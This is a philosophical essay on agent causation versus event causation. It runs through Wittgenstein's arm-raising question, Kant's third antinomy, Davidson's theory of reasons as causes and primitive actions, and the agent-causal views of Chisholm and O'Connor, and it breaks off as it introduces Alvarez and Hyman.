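# Agent causation and the spontaneity of action: Davidson, Strawson and the "I can"

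## What separates doing something from having it happen

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them. Its central problem is what distinguishes the two. A person's arm can go up because she raises it, because a doctor lifts it, or because a muscle goes into spasm, and an observer who saw only the arm might see the same movement each time. In section 621 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein noted that whenever someone raises her arm, her arm goes up, and asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that it goes up from the fact that she raises it.

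Wittgenstein gave no answer, but his remarks around the question raise problems for the obvious ones. One possible answer is a feeling in the muscles. But someone in a laboratory, with his eyes shut and an electric current running through him, may report that he is moving his arm up and down while it lies still, so the feeling can occur without the action. Another is a wish, but Wittgenstein thought that raising your arm voluntarily excludes wishing that it would go up. A third is an act of will, but it is hard to say what sort of act that could be. He thought that it makes no sense to speak of willing to will, and that willing, unless it is a kind of wishing, has to be the action itself. In that case, what is left over is just the action we started with. He also imagined a man who decides to pull a bell at five o'clock and then reports that, when the clock struck, his arm made the movement.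 The man made a decision and the matching movement followed, yet he describes his arm as a spectator would, when he should say that he raised it.

These remarks seem more like a warning against doing the subtraction than a request for its answer. Most philosophers have tried to answer it anyway. According to Audi, in *Wittgenstein’s Subtraction Question*, the plausible answers since the 1950s have been broadly causal, though he calls the most obvious one, that an intention caused the movement, "oversimple". A causal answer also changes what kind of remainder to look for. A footprint differs from a chance dent of the same shape in what made it. If an arm-raising differs from a spasm in the same way, by its history, then it was a mistake to look for an extra ingredient inside the act.

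People who ask Wittgenstein's question may want any of three things: an origin, so that the movement starts with the agent and does not just pass through her; an intention, something she meant by it; or somebody who can be held to account. When a person raises her arm to vote, all three are present, so they are easy to confuse. Other cases lack at least one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *Action* borrows Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider crossing a table. The spider controls its own legs and moves them toward a goal, but nobody holds it responsible. The survey also describes a woman who uses her good right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a path. The left arm goes exactly where she intends, but its movement is only an effect of something she does. A lifeguard who falls asleep may have to answer for a drowning that he neither intended nor set in motion.

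Ordinary grammar does not help much here. Coughing, blushing and thrashing about in a seizure are all things a person "does".

### The terms of the argument

An event is a particular happening with a time and a place, such as the rising of this arm at noon. An agent is whoever or whatever acts, without any assumption about what acting requires. Event causation is one event bringing about another, as a spark brings about a fire. We often name a thing as the cause ("the wind slammed the door"), but we can easily restate this in terms of events, as a gust striking the door and the door swinging shut. A case of agent causation could not be restated this way, because the agent, and no event in or around the agent, would be the cause.

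*Agents and their Actions* compares two camps. Philosophers in the first may hold, for example, that actions are bodily movements caused by events involving the agent's intentions, beliefs and desires. Those in the second, the agent causalists, tend to argue that an agent's freely or intentionally causing something cannot be reduced to one event's causing another. *Agent causation* defends the second position and treats causation by agents and causation by events as species of a single basic idea, "causal production". If that is right, the agent causalist needs only a second kind of thing that can be a cause, not a wholly new notion of causation.

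Determinism is a separate matter. It is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Someone can hold that only events are causes and also that some of them cause their effects by chance. Rejecting determinism doesn't help identify Wittgenstein's remainder, since an undetermined spasm still wouldn't be something the person did.

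Donald Davidson illustrates acting "under a description" with a man who flips a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a burglar he knew nothing about. Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe count this as one act with four descriptions. The man acted intentionally under the first three and unintentionally under the fourth, so whether his act was intentional depends on how it is described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers identify the action with the whole process from the hand's movement to the light's coming on, or with an inner trying that comes before both. This matters to the subtraction because, if the action is the trying, the arm's rising is only one of its effects, like the light's coming on, and taking it away leaves the action whole.

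Describing an act also differs from ascribing it to someone as their own. Two football fans can agree on every touch of the ball before it crossed the line and still dispute whose goal it was. More footage may not settle this, because they want a ruling that credits the goal to a player. H. L. A. Hart claimed in 1949 that sentences such as "she raised her arm" are used primarily to ascribe acts. Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, argues that Hart was wrong to disown this claim after Peter Geach attacked it.

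### Kant's third antinomy

The idea that an action originates in the agent is probably the hardest of these to make sense of. Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of the difficulty in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), as one of his "antinomies", pairs of opposed claims, each with an apparently sound proof. The third antinomy concerns spontaneity, which in Kant's strict sense is a power to begin a series of events without an earlier cause that determines one to do so. The thesis is that some causality is of this kind, and the antithesis is that none is and everything happens according to laws of nature. Kant argues for each by assuming the other and deriving an absurdity.

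The proof of the thesis goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the laws of nature govern all causes. Then whatever happens follows, according to a rule, from some earlier state.
2. That earlier state must itself have come about at some time. Had it always existed, its effect would always have existed too.
3. So the earlier state had a cause of its own, and that cause had another, and so on. Every beginning is only relative, and the series of causes is never complete.
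4. But the law of nature is precisely that nothing happens without a sufficiently determined cause.
5. The supposition, taken without limit, therefore contradicts itself. There must be some cause that starts a series and that no earlier cause determines.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. An opponent can accept that every event has a sufficient cause in the state just before it, but deny that a sufficient cause requires a completed series of earlier causes. Kant has the defender of the antithesis argue something similar, that if you admit no first moment in time, you don't need a first cause either. The defender concedes that an endless series is hard to comprehend, but adds that change is too, and we accept change because experience shows it to us.

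The argument for the antithesis supposes that there is a power of absolute beginning, whose exercise nothing earlier determines by law. Any cause that starts to act was previously not acting, and its change from one state to the other would then have no causal connection with what went before. Kant thinks that experience is unified only because later states follow from earlier ones according to rules, so such a break could never appear in experience, and the power is an "empty thought-entity". Special laws of freedom cannot fill the gap, because a freedom governed by laws would be nature under another name. Freedom from the laws of nature is a release from compulsion, but also from the guidance of every rule. Since a beginning that nothing guides looks much more like a spasm than a deed, this seems to me the more troubling half of the antinomy for anyone who wants actions to originate in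 agents.

So far the thesis concerns the origin of the world. The proof needs only one first beginning, and everything later could follow natural law. Kant allows us to extend the thesis to human beings, but the proof doesn't require it. He says that once the proof has established the power to make such a beginning, though without making it understood, we may also attribute that power to things within the world. One objection is that every event within the world has something before it and so apparently cannot be first. Kant replies with the example of getting up from a chair.

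Kant supposes that a sitting man gets up in complete freedom, without natural causes necessitating it. His rising continues an earlier series of events in time, but it begins a new series in causality, because his decision and his act follow the earlier natural events without arising from them. The consequences of this new series continue without end. Kant's "absolute beginning" is a beginning in causality, and it can happen in the middle of history. The example explains what it would be for a person to begin something, but Kant introduces it with an "if", and it is not evidence that anyone ever has.

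Kant thinks absolute spontaneity matters because it is the proper ground of an action's "imputability", that is, of our being entitled to charge the action to someone. He thus connects origin and accountability, which were separate in the lifeguard example.

Kant resolves the conflict by arguing that we need not choose between the two sides. Both assume that the things we meet in space and time are things in themselves, but Kant thinks they are only appearances. Without that assumption, the same event can have natural causes among the appearances and also a ground that is not an appearance. A person then has two characters. Her empirical character is the regular way her conduct follows from her dispositions and circumstances. Kant is a thorough determinist about this character, and holds that if we could investigate all the appearances of people's wills exhaustively, we could predict every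 human action with certainty. Her intelligible character is what she is apart from how she appears. It is not in time, so nothing earlier determines it and nothing begins in it, though through it she can still be said to begin, of herself, her effects in the world.

Kant's example is a malicious lie. We trace it to the liar's bad education, bad company, shameless temperament and the immediate circumstances, and we believe that these determined it. We still blame him as if he had begun an entirely new series of consequences with that act, because we hold that reason could and should have determined him to act otherwise, whatever his past.

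This solution has serious drawbacks. Considered as an appearance, getting up from the chair has a full set of natural causes, like every other event, and Kant now says that no given action can begin absolutely of itself. He had seemed to describe a fresh start in the middle of the world's course, but the action's freedom now consists in a relation to something outside time. He thinks nobody can explain why a particular intelligible character should produce these actions rather than others. He also says he has not proved that freedom is real, or even possible, but only that it does not conflict with nature. The solution depends entirely on the distinction between appearances and things in themselves. Kant says that freedom cannot be upheld without this distinction, so the antinomy remains unsolved for a reader who rejects it.

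### Who holds what

The later dispute is about whether events and their causes can explain what it is for an action to begin with a person. Davidson uses only events and holds that an action is an event caused by the agent's reasons. He discusses "agent causality" but rejects it as an explanation. Agent causalists such as Roderick Chisholm and Richard Taylor hold that the person herself is the cause. Anscombe and Georg Henrik von Wright think that we understand an action by seeing the agent's reasons for it, which is different from finding its causes. The phenomenologists Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who study experience as a person lives it, start from the "I can", the sense of what one's body can do that comes before any judgement about it. Paul Ricoeur returns to Kant's antinomy for his account of initiative, an agent's intentional intervention that begins something new in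 the world. Hart and P. F. Strawson move the discussion toward how people assign acts and respond to one another's conduct, but their views are easily confused. The "ascription of responsibility" is Hart's phrase, while Strawson wrote separately about ascribing states of mind to persons and about resentment.

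## Davidson: actions as events caused by reasons

Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) collects the papers in which he worked out his view, starting with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" from 1963. When that paper came out, many philosophers were convinced that a person's reasons for acting could not be causes. Gilbert Ryle, Elizabeth Anscombe, Stuart Hampshire and A. I. Melden had argued for this, partly under Wittgenstein's influence. Davidson defended what he called the ancient and commonsense position that when we explain an action by giving the agent's reason, we are giving a cause. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with demolishing the consensus so thoroughly that people now often regard the causal view as an obvious truth.

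### What a reason explains

In the light-switch case from Davidson's 1963 paper, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as a single action. Hornsby, in *Anomalousness*, also counts one action, but she treats flipping the switch and turning on the light as different things the man did. This difference seems to be mostly about terminology.

Descriptions matter because a reason explains an action only under some of them. The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, and his flipping the switch was also his alerting the prowler. If a reason explained an action under every description, it would follow that he alerted the prowler because he wanted to turn on the light, which is plainly wrong. Davidson adds that the man's wanting to turn on the light doesn't explain his illuminating the room either. Whether he illuminated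 the room intentionally depends on what else he wanted. Ferrero, in *Intention*, illustrates this with an electrician who flips a switch only to test the circuit. She foresees the room will light up but doesn't care whether it does. Ferrero asks whether her illuminating the room is unintentional in the same way as alerting an unknown prowler would be, and points out that Davidson doesn't address such cases.

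Davidson calls the explaining pair of attitudes a "primary reason". Take an action A and a description d of it. R is the agent's primary reason for doing A under d only if R has two parts:

- a favourable attitude (a "pro attitude") toward actions that have a certain property;
- a belief that A, described as d, has that property.

In the example, the property is turning on the light, and the man believes that flipping this switch has it. His attitude is general, since any of an indefinite number of actions would have satisfied him, not just a flip made at an exact moment with a certain finger. The belief is needed to connect what he wants with what he does.

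Davidson counts a wide range of things as pro attitudes, including desires, moral principles, economic prejudices, a lifelong love of children and a sudden fancy. The agent doesn't even have to think that the action is worth doing. A man might have a yen all his life to drink a can of paint, and finally give in to it, without ever believing that drinking paint was a good idea. A primary reason therefore justifies an action only in the thin sense that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for it.

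We seldom state both the desire and the belief that explain an action. Someone who says that she is pulling up weeds because she wants a beautiful lawn doesn't need to add that she believes weeding helps. Many explanations mention neither the desire nor the belief but still depend on both. If jealousy is the motive for a poisoning, the poisoner presumably believes that his act will harm his rival or end his own misery, and wants that outcome.

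### The "because" argument

Davidson's opponents could have accepted most of this. They thought that a reason makes an action intelligible by showing its point. Davidson agrees, but he thinks this account leaves something out, because a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, yet not for that reason.

In one of Davidson's examples, a man poisons Charles. The poisoner wants to save Charles pain, and he also wants Charles out of the way. Each desire, together with the belief that poison will achieve it, makes the poisoning intelligible. He had both desires when he acted, but perhaps only one moved him, and he can be wrong about which, particularly since one motive is more flattering. Both reasons fit the act, so comparing how well they fit can't show which one moved him. Davidson holds that the poisoner acted for the reason that caused him to act. More generally, a man may have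 exercised and also have wanted to lose weight and thought exercise would help. To say that he exercised because of this desire and belief, we have to add that this primary reason caused his exercising.

The main rival to Davidson's view at the time was the idea that we explain an action by fitting it into a pattern. Melden's example is a driver who raises his arm to signal as he approaches a turn, knowing that he ought to signal and how to do it. Melden suggests that to raise one's arm in these circumstances is to signal, and that once we see this, we understand what the driver did. Davidson objects that we still don't know why he raised his arm. Everything Melden describes could be true of a driver who raised his arm to wave at a friend. That driver had a reason to signal, but it wasn't his reason for raising his arm. If we reply that the relevant pattern is that of an action done for a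 reason, we use the relation we wanted to understand. Cause and effect also form a pattern, which we understand as well as any.

Davidson says that, without a satisfactory alternative, the best argument for his kind of scheme is that it alone promises to explain the connection between reasons and actions. This does not rule out explaining the "because" without causes, as Anscombe and von Wright both tried to do. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, thinks that Davidson's answer has made it hard to understand how the agent's own reasons help explain what she did, and offers a more minimal account. But the poisoner is a good test for any such account, because the account has to tell apart two motives when the agent had both and either would have made sense of the act.

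### Are reasons too close to actions to cause them?

Davidson spends the rest of the 1963 paper on objections. One is that attitudes and beliefs are states, whereas causes are events. He replies that we often cite states as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. He concedes that some event must also have triggered the effect. With actions, this event is often easy to find. The driver signalled when he noticed his turn coming up. In other cases we may not know what the event was, just as we may not know what finally made the bridge collapse.

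Melden's more serious objection is that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. We find out by looking that a spark caused a fire. But we pick out a desire to turn on the light by mentioning the act of turning on the light, so the two seem to be connected by meaning. Davidson replies that causal relations hold between events, while logical relations hold between descriptions of them. Suppose that A caused B. Then "the cause of B" is a correct description of A, and using it gives us the sentence "The cause of B caused B", which is true by logic alone. It would be absurd to conclude that A did not cause B. In a later essay he gives a less artificial example, the word "snowblink", which his dictionary defines as a white glow on the underside of clouds caused by light reflected from snow. It is a necessary truth that light reflected from snow causes snowblink, but the light still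 causes it.

Davidson also denies that the logical connection is as tight as the objection assumes. A desire is more than a disposition to act on it, because we have other ways to tell what somebody wants, such as her feelings and the actions that the desire does not explain. If wanting to turn on the light just meant being disposed to do whatever one believes will turn it on, the desire would resemble solubility, which we define by the single test of whether a thing dissolves when put in water. Citing solubility still explains something, since things can dissolve for other reasons, but a desire can explain more.

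Another objection is that causes require laws, and there don't seem to be any laws connecting reasons with actions. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré noted that if we say someone did something because of a threat, we don't imply that she would do it again in the same circumstances. Davidson accepts that no strict laws connect reasons with actions, because to predict what a person will do we would have to weigh everything else she wants and believes. But he thinks a causal claim only implies that *some* law covers the two events under *some* description. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody expects to find a law about events reported on those pages, and a precise law probably wouldn't mention hurricanes or catastrophes either. Similarly, the laws that cover a desire and an action might be neurological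 or physical. In "Mental Events" (1970) he developed this into "anomalous monism", the view that mental events are also physical events, and that strict laws cover them only under non-psychological descriptions. The problem, as Ferrero puts it, is that reasons are then not causes in virtue of the features that make them justify. Davidson can still say that one of the poisoner's two motives caused the action, but it is harder for him to say that it did so because it was a wish to spare Charles pain. This is a problem because we wanted to know which motive moved the man.

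### The form of a sentence about an action

All of this assumes that there is an event for the different descriptions to describe. Davidson says that he was uneasy about this in 1963, because an ordinary sentence like "Jones buttered the toast" contains words for Jones and the toast but none for an event. "The Logical Form of Action Sentences" (1967) was his solution.

He started from a problem that Anthony Kenny had raised. "Jones buttered the toast at midnight" entails "Jones buttered the toast". It is natural to analyse the shorter sentence as a relation between two things, Jones and the toast, and the longer one as a relation between three, with midnight as the third. But then the sentences contain two different predicates, and nothing in their form explains why one follows from the other. We would need yet another predicate for "in the bathroom", another for "with a knife", and so on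 with no obvious end. Davidson proposed that the verb has an extra place, which we don't see in English, for an event:

∃x (Buttered(Jones, the toast, x) & At(midnight, x))

In words, there is an event x such that x was a buttering of the toast by Jones, and x took place at midnight. If we drop the part about midnight, we are left with

∃x (Buttered(Jones, the toast, x))

which is the form of "Jones buttered the toast". The inference is now as simple as the one from "There is a house that is downtown and has a fireplace" to "There is a house that is downtown". We can add the bathroom and the knife as further conjuncts about the same x. The formula says that there was at least one such buttering and doesn't name any particular one, so it would remain true if Jones had buttered the toast twice.

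Jones and the event have separate places in Davidson's formula, so an action sentence relates a person to an event. This matters because people sometimes suspect that an account based on events has no room for the person who acts. But the formula doesn't explain what makes Jones an agent. His name would have the same place in "Jones caught malaria", and catching malaria isn't something he did in the relevant sense. Davidson says that some verbs simply imply agency and others don't, and that we know which ones do by understanding them.

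Kenny tried to make agency explicit with sentences of the form "Jones brought it about that the toast was buttered". Davidson points out that a doctor can bring it about that a patient has no appendix by running him over with a car, but we wouldn't say that the doctor removed the patient's appendix. If we repair the analysis by adding that the patient has had his appendix removed *by the doctor*, the analysis then contains the sentence we wanted to analyse.

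We can't treat "intentionally" as another conjunct, "x was intentional", because the same event can be intentional under one description and not under another. Davidson suggests "It was intentional of Jones that Jones buttered the toast", which mentions Jones twice. Hector-Neri Castañeda objected that repeating the name isn't quite right. Oedipus intentionally sought the slayer of Laius, but he might have done so without knowing that he was Oedipus, so we need something like "he himself" in place of the second name. Davidson accepted the correction and agreed that a full analysis of sentences about intention contains an element of this kind that we cannot eliminate.

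### Why intentions came back

In 1963 Davidson thought that intentions were not things. If James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, Davidson took "the intention" not to name something in James but only to help describe his going to church in terms of his reason. He gave this up in "Intending" (1978), because people can intend to do things that they never do. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house without ever building one, starting on one or even deliberating about it. Here there is no action to redescribe, so the intention has to be a state of the person. And if she is in that state before she acts, it would be very odd if it had no role once she began. He argues that this state is not a belief that one will act, because the approach of a squall is a reason for intending to shorten sail and not, in itself, a reason for believing that one will. It isn't just a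 desire either, since someone might want to go to London next week but not intend to, because the trip would interfere with things they want more. He concludes that an intention is an "all-out" judgement that an action of a certain kind is desirable, given what the agent believes about the future, while a desire corresponds to the judgement that an action is desirable in some respect. Ferrero calls this a reversal of the earlier position. Davidson later wrote that he had expected to explain intending easily in terms of acting with an intention, but that intending turned out to be the basic notion.

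### Three ways of spilling coffee

The 1963 paper is about actions done for a reason. "Agency" (1971) asks a broader question, which is close to Wittgenstein's: which of the events in a person's life are things she does, and which merely happen to her? Davidson considers three situations in which someone could truthfully say "I spilled the coffee":

- She spills it on purpose.
- She empties her cup on purpose, thinking that it contains tea, but it contains coffee.
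- Somebody jiggles her hand.

Spilling the coffee is her action in the first two situations, even though in the second she thought it was tea and didn't mean to spill coffee. It isn't her action when somebody jiggles her hand. In the first two situations she was intentionally emptying the cup, and that same event can also be described as her spilling the coffee. Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what she did was intentional under some description.

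The criterion handles some difficult-looking cases. Hamlet doesn't intentionally kill Polonius, but he intentionally kills the man behind the arras, who is Polonius, so killing Polonius is something he does. Nobody can intentionally misread a sign, since a misreading is a failed attempt to read it correctly, but misreading a sign is still reading it, which people do intentionally. Tripping over the edge of a rug on the way to breakfast doesn't count as an action, even though the walking was intentional, because the walking caused the tripping and is a different event. The criterion also doesn't require agents to know that they are succeeding in what they intend. Davidson's example is a man making carbon copies.

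Whether an event is intentional depends on how it is described, but whether it is an action does not. Davidson infers that there is a definite class of events that are actions, although there is no class of intentional actions. This suggests to him that agency is a simpler notion than intention. If so, his explanation of agency by means of intention is disappointing, because it analyses, in his words, "the obscure by appeal to the more obscure". He therefore looks for a mark of agency that doesn't mention intention, and the obvious candidate is causation.

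### Primitive actions and the accordion

Causation is helpful at first. If someone puts poison in another man's grapefruit and the man dies, we say that the poisoner caused the death. Davidson takes this as a short way of saying that something the poisoner did, putting in the poison, caused the death. That is ordinary event causation, and it explains why the killing is the poisoner's doing. But it explains this by way of another thing that he did. At some point we must reach things that a person does without doing them by doing something else, and Davidson calls these primitive actions. He thinks that they are bodily movements, if we use the term generously enough to include standing still. (Mental acts, like deciding, he sets aside as difficult.)

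Davidson counts moving a finger as a primitive action, even though to do it you have to contract certain muscles and perhaps make something happen in your brain. He accepts that you do these things, but he argues that doing something that causes your finger to move just is moving your finger, not an earlier action that causes you to move it. He also holds that tying your shoelaces is just moving your fingers. One might object that most people couldn't make those movements without the laces and have no idea how to describe them. Davidson replies that they can describe them as moving their fingers in just the way required to tie their shoelaces. This description is trivial and mentions the laces, but it describes the movement of the fingers.

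The consequences of a primitive action give us more and more ways to say what the agent did. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect. Once the man at the light switch has moved his finger, we can infer from the results that he turned on the light and alerted the prowler, whether or not he intended both. The effect applies only to agents. If an officer presses a button to order tea, but it fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, then he sank the *Bismarck*. If a wave throws him against the same button, he didn't, although the consequences are identical. Likewise, a batter whose ball goes through a window has broken the window, but we don't say that the bat broke it. Davidson therefore treats the accordion effect as a sign of action, but not as an explanation of agency, since it doesn't show what makes the original finger movement an action.

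In discussing the accordion effect, Feinberg and J. L. Austin sometimes wrote as though an action itself got longer to take in its effects. Davidson thinks that only the description gets longer. His example is a queen who moves her hand so that poison pours into the king's ear and kills him. If the killing were a further action caused by her hand movement, the queen would have caused herself to kill the king, and she would still have had a killing to perform after pouring the poison. But pouring it was enough. Davidson also rejects the view that the killing is a longer event that starts with the pouring and ends with the death. He argues that in moving her hand the queen was doing something that caused the king's death, and that to do something that causes a death is to kill. If both claims are right, the killing was the hand movement and took no longer than it did.

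Davidson generalises: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In a note from 1979 he admits that this is misleading out of context, since a person who moves the earth seems to do more than move her body. He means only that she doesn't perform another action besides moving her body.

Suppose the king takes a day to die. An obvious objection is that if the queen's pouring the poison was her killing him, then she killed him a day before he died, which sounds absurd.

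Davidson replies in "Agency" that we are confusing a feature of the description with a feature of the event. When we call the pouring a killing, we describe it by its effect. The effect comes later, but the event we are describing need not last until then. Once the queen has poured the poison, she has nothing left to do, and the poison causes the death without her. Similarly, nobody would call a shot the first of a war until war broke out, but we don't infer that the shot lasted until then. The comparison removes some of the oddity, because we can now see why it would be wrong to announce, while the king was still breathing, that the queen had killed him. We still don't know how to date the killing, which Davidson himself found difficult. He published one solution in 1969, but by 1985, in an essay on whether Odysseus slew Antinous when he shot the arrow or when Antinous died, he had abandoned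 it for another.

Davidson's argument about agent causality doesn't depend much on whether the killing and the pouring are the same event. Someone who thinks the killing is a longer event than the pouring must still explain what made the pouring the queen's own act.

### The dilemma against agent causality

Event causation explains how the king's death came to be the queen's doing, given that she moved her hand. It doesn't explain, in the same way, what made the movement of her hand her doing. The agent causalist says that she herself caused it. Davidson argues that this gets us nowhere. We can set out his argument as follows:

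1. Everything a person does is a primitive action, perhaps under a description that mentions its effects. So to understand agency we need to understand the relation between a person and her primitive actions.
2. Suppose that this relation is agent causality. Then the person's causing her primitive action is either an event distinct from that action or not.
3. Suppose that it is a distinct event. Then it is either an action of hers or not.
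4. If it is an action, then she performed the original action by doing something else. But in that case the original action was not primitive, which contradicts what we supposed.
5. If it is not an action, then we have explained her agency by means of a causing that is not a doing, and this is even more obscure than agency.
6. Suppose instead that it is not a distinct event. Then to say that she caused the action is to say no more than that she was its agent, which is what we wanted to explain.
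7. So agent causality does not explain the relation between a person and her primitive actions.

Steps 3 to 5 are a version of an old problem about acts of will. Many philosophers used to say that when a person raises her arm voluntarily, a prior act of will makes the arm go up. Ferrero notes that whoever says this has to decide whether the act of will is itself an action. If it is, we need to explain what makes *it* hers, and a further act of will would only raise the question again. If it isn't, it is one more thing that happens in her, and it is hard to see how it could turn the arm's rising into something she does. An agent causalist who regards the causing as a separate event faces the same choice.

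Many agent causalists would deny that it is a separate event, so step 6 matters most. Davidson supports this step by comparing the agent with a brick that breaks a window. Saying that the brick broke the window explains something because we can add that the brick's movement caused the breaking, and we can look for evidence of a law that connects such movements with such breakings. When a person causes her own primitive action, there is no second event to mention and no law to look for. Davidson concludes that the word "cause" adds nothing here. But agent causalists already accept that there is no second event. To persuade them, Davidson must also assume that a causal claim explains something only if we can expand it in this way, and they have replies to that assumption.

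Davidson's conclusion is also more modest than people sometimes suppose. In a reply to Roderick Chisholm, he says he has no objection to calling agents causes, but thinks we understand this only when we can reduce it to one event's causing another. His complaint is that agent causality doesn't explain anything.

In his 1963 paper, Davidson argued that an action's causes include the agent's reasons. In "Agency", however, he says that the ordinary causality relevant to agency concerns the effects of actions rather than their causes. It lets us redescribe the queen's hand movement as a killing, but it doesn't analyse the relation between her and the movement. The two papers are consistent, because "Agency" deliberately sets aside the possibility of analysing intention in causal terms. All he says there about the relation is that the movement was intentional under some description.

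Much therefore depends on whether causes can explain intention. Davidson's best formulation was that a person acts with an intention if attitudes and beliefs that make sense of her action cause it "in the right way". In 1963 he hoped to specify the right way. By 1973 he despaired of doing so, because of cases like the climber whose wish to drop his companion unnerves him so much that he lets go. He had also concluded that nobody could define what an agent is free to do in purely causal terms. He still thought that reasons are causes and that freedom to act is a causal power. But in his later introduction he conceded that the central request of "Agency", for an analysis of what makes an event somebody's action, "goes unanswered".

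## Agent causation: the person as the cause

Agent causalists think Davidson couldn't say what makes a basic movement somebody's action because he considered only events as causes. They think the cause is the person herself.

The idea goes back at least to Thomas Reid's *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). Reid reserved the words "cause" and "agent" for a being that produces some change by its own active power. He held that a power to produce an effect implies a power not to produce it. By this test a fire has no active power to burn paper, since it can't hold back, and Reid saw no good ground for ascribing active power to any inanimate thing. Clarke and Reed, in *Free Will and Agential Powers*, point out that Locke and Hume also wrote about free will in terms of powers, though their accounts were very different from Reid's. Scholars still disagree about whether Reid was an agent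 causalist in the modern sense, as Buckareff notes in *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?*

### Chisholm's argument from responsibility

Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, considers a man who shoots another. If the man is responsible, there was a moment at which he could have fired and could also have refrained, so nothing outside his power made him fire. If someone had forced his finger onto the trigger, or hypnotised him, he wouldn't be responsible. Chisholm thinks the same holds if the man's own beliefs and desires caused him to fire, unless he was responsible for having them. He compares a weak-willed man who gives in to a "flood of desire" to a dam that breaks in a real flood. But the shot must have had some cause, because nobody would be responsible for an uncaused shot. If that cause wasn't an event, it can only have been the man himself.

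Defenders of determinism usually replied that "he could have done otherwise" only means that he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. Chisholm answers that this conditional could be true of a man who was unable to choose otherwise, and that such a man could not have done otherwise.

Chisholm's argument has a gap. He assumes that if the man's desires caused the shot, the man could not have refrained, but a cause can make its effect likely without guaranteeing it. If the man's desires caused the shot in this way, he might have refrained, even though the shot had a cause. To close the gap, an agent causalist has to show that the man would not control whether he fired in such a case. The usual argument is that the outcome would be a matter of luck. This argument is risky because critics make the same complaint about agent causation.

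Chisholm illustrates his positive view with a line from Aristotle, in which a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff and a man moves the hand. The hand's motion caused the staff's motion, which caused the stone's. Chisholm calls this causation of one event by another "transeunt", and we can trace it further back through events in the muscles and the brain. But he holds that the man himself, not another event, caused at least one of these events, presumably one in the brain. He calls this causation by an agent "immanent". Chisholm thus places the origin of an action in the nervous system rather than outside time, where Kant had placed it.

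An obvious objection is that people don't do anything to their brains when they pick up a staff, and may not even know that they have brains. Chisholm replies with Melden's distinction between doing something and making something happen. Someone who picks up a staff also makes air particles move and takes the weight off some blades of grass, without knowing it. Chisholm thinks he makes the brain event happen in the same way, although the brain event causes the staff's motion, which in turn causes the air to move. Davidson thought the distinction neither clear nor useful, since moving the air seemed to him to be something the person does.

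Chisholm accepts that this makes each of us, when we act, "a prime mover unmoved". He also accepts that, strictly speaking, there can be no science of man, because no description of someone's beliefs, desires and surroundings implies what he will try to do. He still thinks desires have some influence, and he illustrates it with an official who would never solicit a bribe but couldn't bring himself to stop someone from leaving $10,000 behind his garage. The official's desire inclines him without necessitating, in the sense that he can resist making the bribe happen but can't resist letting it happen. This shows how a desire can limit what a person is able to do, but not how it explains something he does freely, which is what Davidson's example of the poisoner with two motives requires.

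Chisholm eventually gave up the view. In a 1995 essay he wrote that it had been a mistake to suggest that causation by agents doesn't reduce to causation by events. He now considered agent causation a subspecies of event causation.

### O'Connor on causing an intention

By then Timothy O'Connor was defending a revised version. In *Agent causation* he prefers to call agents "not wholly moved movers", which allows reasons a larger role. On his account, a person who decides freely causes an intention, and her deciding consists in her causing it. Her reasons shape her power to produce the intention but don't help produce it. So at any moment each decision open to her has an objective probability between zero and one, which shifts as reasons and other influences affect her.

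On O'Connor's view, then, a reason explains a decision by its goal. The agent causes an intention with a content like "I will do this for the sake of that", and her reason is the one whose goal appears in that content. Davidson's poisoner, for example, acted to spare Charles pain if that goal was in the intention he formed. This answers the question of which motive he acted on without making the motive a cause. But the poisoner can be wrong about his motive, so O'Connor would have to allow that people can misread the content of their own intentions. It would help to know what makes one reading correct, if it isn't that one of the motives was the cause.

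O'Connor also argues that prior events can't cause an agent to cause an intention. *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism* discusses this argument using the example of a doorbell. Wiring up a doorbell so that a current will ring it is different from setting off the ringing. To set off one event's causing another, you bring about the first event. Other causal processes begin with an event, but an agent's causing of an intention begins with an agent, so there is no first event to bring about. This argument seems too quick, because if you drop zinc into acid, you set off the acid's dissolving the zinc, and the acid isn't an event either. O'Connor could once have replied that events do the real causing in the acid. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, he now holds that all causation is fundamentally causation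 by substances, meaning persisting things such as acids and people, which makes that reply much harder to give.

Buckareff accepts that things have real causal powers but denies that this leads to agent causation. A ball rolls on a hard surface because of its shape. Similarly, a person can cause an intention only because she has certain powers, and the intention results when those powers operate together with her reasons. Buckareff concludes that the powers do all the causing. He adds an exclusion principle, on which, if one thing produces an effect, nothing distinct from it produces the same effect at that time (setting aside cases with two sufficient causes). So if the person's powers produce the intention, she does not produce it herself.

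Agent causalists reply that only the things that have powers do anything, not the powers themselves. A knife cuts because it is sharp, but we don't think of the knife and its sharpness as rival causes of the cut. Buckareff answers that when an object brings something about, it is active only in virtue of some of its properties, not as a whole. That seems right, but few agent causalists would deny it. The principle of exclusion helps him only if a person and the exercise of her powers are rival causes, which is the point in dispute.

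### Agents without acts of will

Chisholm and O'Connor both hold that the person first causes something in her head, which starts a chain that ends with her arm moving. Maria Alvarez and John Hyman think this first step is unnecessary. In *Agents and their Actions* they argue that agents cause the results of their actions, and that an action isn't an event.

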